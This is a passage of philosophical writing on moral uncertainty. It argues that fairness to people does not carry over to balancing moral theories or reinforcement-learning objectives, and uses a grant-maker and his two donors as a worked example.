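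If Ann gets 12 and Bob gets 1, Bob can complain, but no one is wronged in the same way when a project scores badly on a theory such as all-species utilitarianism. If the theory is true, some animals lose, but its scores already include that loss. Sepielli raised this objection to Lockhart's proposal to treat theories like voters, and it applies to other objectives too. As Hayes and colleagues put it in their 2022 guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning, objectives are not agents. Fan and colleagues mention a self-driving car that has to balance speed against comfort. Driving too slowly isn't unfair to speed, though it may let down the passengers.

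The conditions that make a rule fair to people are also much less convincing for theories. Impartiality would require Abdullah, the grant-maker, to give both of his theories the same influence even if he were 99 per cent confident in one of them. Under the transfer principle, he would have to move points from the higher-scoring theory to the other. But a low score doesn't mean a theory is in need, and he can't compare the two scores without an exchange rate. He may still want to balance his theories out of caution, in case the one he neglects is true, but he can't justify this as fair.

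Fairness does matter when different people hold the theories. Suppose Abdullah is spending money that two donors gave in equal parts. One believes in all-species utilitarianism and the other in the humans-only version. If he spent it all on vegan leaflets, he would be using the second donor's money for something she considers worthless, and she could reasonably complain. Disease eradication scores 15 and 9 on their two theories, so both would get something they value. Abdullah would have a reason to look for such a compromise even if he were certain that one donor was wrong.
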